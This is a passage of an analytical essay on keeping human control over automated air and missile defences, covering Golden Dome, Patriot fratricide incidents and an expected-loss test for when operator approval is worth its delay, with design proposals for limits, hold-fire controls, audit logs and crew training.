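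Human Rights Watch (2023) called the American directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons, and noted that the International Committee of the Red Cross sees an urgent need for binding international rules. In 2021, the committee called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict, and for limits on the targets, area and duration of use of all others.

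The Red Cross argued in a 2019 paper on AI in armed conflict that decision-support software should help people decide, and should not replace their judgement where lives are at risk. Requiring a person to approve each recommendation is not enough to meet that standard, because an operator who approves one in 1.5 seconds has hardly had time to read it, let alone judge it.

### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the planned missile shield for the United States, is meant to connect existing and new sensors and weapons, including interceptors in orbit. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports a projected budget of $180 billion, though independent estimates exceed $1 trillion.

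In August 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, disclosed its first two large-scale tests. One was in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. His deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, said the tests were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, over the longest ranges the military had tried. Officials called the results promising but gave few details, so the tests provide little public evidence about how well the software chooses targets or what its operators could do to stop it.

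On 14 September, Guetlein said that control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and that the system could move towards more automation as the threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme and write from the viewpoint of the companies that hope to build it. They accept that nobody could approve each shot in a large attack. An interceptor in orbit can hit a rising missile only while the missile's engine is burning and the interceptor's orbit has brought it within range.

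They object that Guetlein's plan describes a slider without naming who moves it. Somebody has to decide whether the threat has accelerated and which shots the system may then take by itself. The enemy may also learn what moves the slider. If the system switches to automatic fire whenever it detects more than ten threats, an enemy could launch eleven cheap decoys just as the defender's aircraft are returning, so that the defender's weapons fire on its own planes.

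Changing the setting also takes time. If an officer needs 60 seconds to authorise automatic fire, a missile that arrives in 50 seconds will hit before the system can respond. The officer would therefore have to authorise automatic fire after a warning but before an attack, and might then leave it on for hours without an attack.

Gopalaswamy and Dant reply that officials can write the rules in advance and rehearse them. Their example is Israel's Home Front Command, which warns civilians of attacks. A radar detection can trigger its warning within seconds without human involvement, because the command wrote the rules beforehand and has practised them against thousands of real launches.

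This answer works well for warnings but less well for weapons. Suppose an unnecessary trip to a shelter causes a loss of 1 and a missed warning causes a loss of 100. Issuing the warning is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1%. At the air base, engaging an aircraft that was either an attacker or harmless was best only when the chance that it was an attacker was above 66%. Far more false alarms are therefore acceptable when issuing warnings than when firing weapons. Golden Dome's designers will also have no record of thousands of real attacks to rehearse against, so they will depend more on simulation.

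Rules written in advance could still settle who has the authority to act. They could name the officer who may allow automatic fire, require launch detections from two different kinds of sensor, limit automatic fire to missiles from one region, and end the permission after 15 minutes unless the officer renews it. Gopalaswamy and Dant found no such rules among the contracts awarded so far. DefenseScoop reports that nine companies are guiding the development of the command network, which carries orders to fire but does not replace rules about when to give them.

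### When approval is worth the wait

Whether a person should approve each shot depends on how many mistakes the person would catch and how many attackers would get through during the delay. Approval lowers the expected loss if:

p × s × F > (1 − p) × d × A

Here p is the probability that the object is harmless, s is the probability that the operator recognises a harmless object in time, and F is the loss from shooting one down. d is the probability that the delay lets an attacker through, and A is the resulting loss.

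The next table uses invented probabilities and sets both losses at 100. For simplicity, it assumes that automatic fire hits everything, including harmless objects.

| | Missile alarm in a salvo | Lone unidentified aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the object is harmless | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Probability that the delay lets an attacker through | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Expected loss with automatic fire | 1 | 50 |
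| Expected loss with approval, if operators recognise 80% of harmless objects | 29.9 | 11 |
| Expected loss with approval, if operators recognise 10% | 30.6 | 46 |

The first column supports the argument that people cannot keep up. CSIS expects the volume of data and the pace of decisions in warfare with large numbers of drones to overwhelm human operators. Events in Iraq in 2003 also show the danger of strict approval rules. After the second Patriot shootdown, according to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the US Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Because a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask permission, the restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight. It did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

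But the argument applies to salvos, not to a single aircraft with 100 seconds to spare. A defender can also gain time without giving up approval. A radar that detected the missiles at 200 km instead of 100 km would add 50 seconds, and approving a whole salvo at once would take only one decision.

The second column supports keeping people in charge where identity is uncertain. Hawley calls Patriot's automatic mode "brittle", meaning it copes badly with unusual or ambiguous cases. The designers adapted it from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly there, and in a nuclear war the defender would accept a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly and civil aircraft.

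Human judgement can fail too. The crew of the Vincennes misread correct data, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could see little beyond what the software showed them. An operator who sees only the same evidence as the software may have nothing to add. Approval is most useful when the operator can get new information, for example by calling a control centre, checking a list of returning aircraft or waiting for another radar measurement.

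Holding fire can also be the wrong choice. Gopalaswamy and Dant describe the January 2024 attack on Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, where an enemy drone arrived at the same time as a returning friendly one. Nobody fired an interceptor, and the enemy drone killed three soldiers. The two also describe drones flying over a base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. Base personnel detected the drones but could not establish their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act, a problem that faster software would not have solved.

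Hawley's argument concerns the last row of the table. Hawley writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Requiring operators' approval cuts the expected loss from 50 to 46 if they recognise only 10% of harmless aircraft, and to 11 if they recognise 80%. The rule and the button are the same in both cases, so an inspector who checked only that a person was at the console would miss the difference.

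According to Hawley, the Pentagon had required "positive human control" of air defences for about 20 years without clearly defining it. Developers and users assured others that they met the requirement even when human control meant little more than having "a warm body" at the controls. An American general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert for that long, and operators who rarely control a system themselves lose the skill to take over.

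Hawley agrees that the Army should train crews better, but doubts that anyone knows how much training would be enough, and thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. Hawley still supports a high level of automation against large missile attacks, where an operator who trusts the system too little could also cause a disaster.

Before turning on automatic fire in any system with a human on the loop, a commander could therefore ask whether it would be acceptable with nobody at the console. It would be acceptable against the salvo in the table, because automatic fire has the lowest expected loss there. Firing automatically on the lone aircraft would be unacceptable without an operator, so the commander needs evidence that the operators can catch mistakes.

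### Limits by zone, target type and time

Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode is that it is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence what it does. A designer could instead let the air base limit automatic fire to certain targets, places and periods.

A time limit on automatic fire reduces the number of friendly aircraft at risk. Suppose six friendly aircraft pass the base every hour and the software would wrongly fire at one in 1,000. If automatic fire is on all day, 144 aircraft pass, and the software would fire at one by mistake about once a week on average. If it is on for only ten minutes after a launch warning, one aircraft passes, and the chance of a mistake is one in 1,000. The benefit shrinks if friendly aircraft tend to return during attacks, as they did when the Gettysburg fired.

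A limit by target type could allow automatic fire only at objects faster than 1,500 metres a second, which would exclude airliners and fighters. But this limit works only if the track is real. In Hawley's 2017 account of the F/A-18 shootdown, electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track. The interceptor flew towards the false track, searched with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. A speed limit would not have prevented this if the false track had a missile's speed, but a ban on automatic fire into airspace that friendly aircraft were using might have.

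### Blocking automatic fire when identity data are poor

The software could also turn off automatic fire when the equipment that identifies aircraft is unreliable. At the air base, a single known friendly aircraft's failure to reply made passive measures better than engaging, so one such failure should also require human approval before firing.

In that example, even working equipment gets no reply from one friendly aircraft in ten, so the block would often come on unnecessarily. This does little harm when the operator has 100 seconds to decide, but it would do great harm during a missile attack, and an enemy might jam the IFF system to trigger the block. The block should therefore cover only targets that the system needs IFF to identify. That would exclude an object approaching at 2,000 metres a second, which is too fast to be a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

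### A hold-fire control that crews understand

An operator who has doubts needs a quick way to stop the system from firing. Between the two Patriot shootdowns, commanders tried to provide one by keeping launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode, to allow a second look before any shot.

When the false missile track appeared, the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare. But the software was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The officer either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

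The two actions should have had separate controls. Making a launcher ready should never also give permission to fire, and the display should show what will happen next, such as "will fire when ready". Patriot lets crews stop a missile already in flight, and they need to practise doing so. If an interceptor takes 40 seconds to reach its target, an operator who spots a mistake just after launch may still have time to stop the missile.

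### Showing the best reason not to fire

When the software recommends engaging, it could also show the strongest evidence against doing so. It can find that evidence by comparing how probable each report is under the leading hypothesis and under the alternatives. If the air base's receiver had detected no fire-control radar, the display could show this next to "engage", because the lack of a detection is about twice as likely with a harmless aircraft as with an attacker. On the Vincennes, the display could have shown "climbing, civil IFF code".

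The software can also show which report the recommendation depends on most. At the air base, that is the missing IFF reply, so the operator should check the IFF equipment first if there is time.

Operators can read one line in a few seconds, but not in 1.5 seconds during a salvo. The line could also make them hesitate over real attackers. Designers should test it with both attacking and harmless aircraft and count how many of each operators let through.

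### Logs and wrong advice in training

The directive requires that the relevant personnel be able to audit a system's technology and data sources. If a system's level of automation can change, the log should record who changed it, when, and on what evidence, and what the operator saw before each shot. Investigators could then tell whether an operator had ignored a warning or never received one. The Senate bill would also require the Pentagon to report to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons.

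Crews also need practice with wrong advice. If the software makes a mistake in one alarm out of 1,000, a trainee who sees 20 realistic alarms has a 98% chance of seeing no mistakes. If instructors make the advice wrong in one alarm out of ten, the chance of seeing at least one mistake rises to 88%. Instructors would then have to tell trainees that real mistakes are much rarer, or crews might doubt the system when a real missile is coming.

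Hawley recommends building expertise with "tough cases" instead of fixed drills. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to its Patriot training and taught crews how to question the software's labels. But it did not make the training much longer, and Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Soldiers also moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient, so the Army would also have to change how it assigns them.
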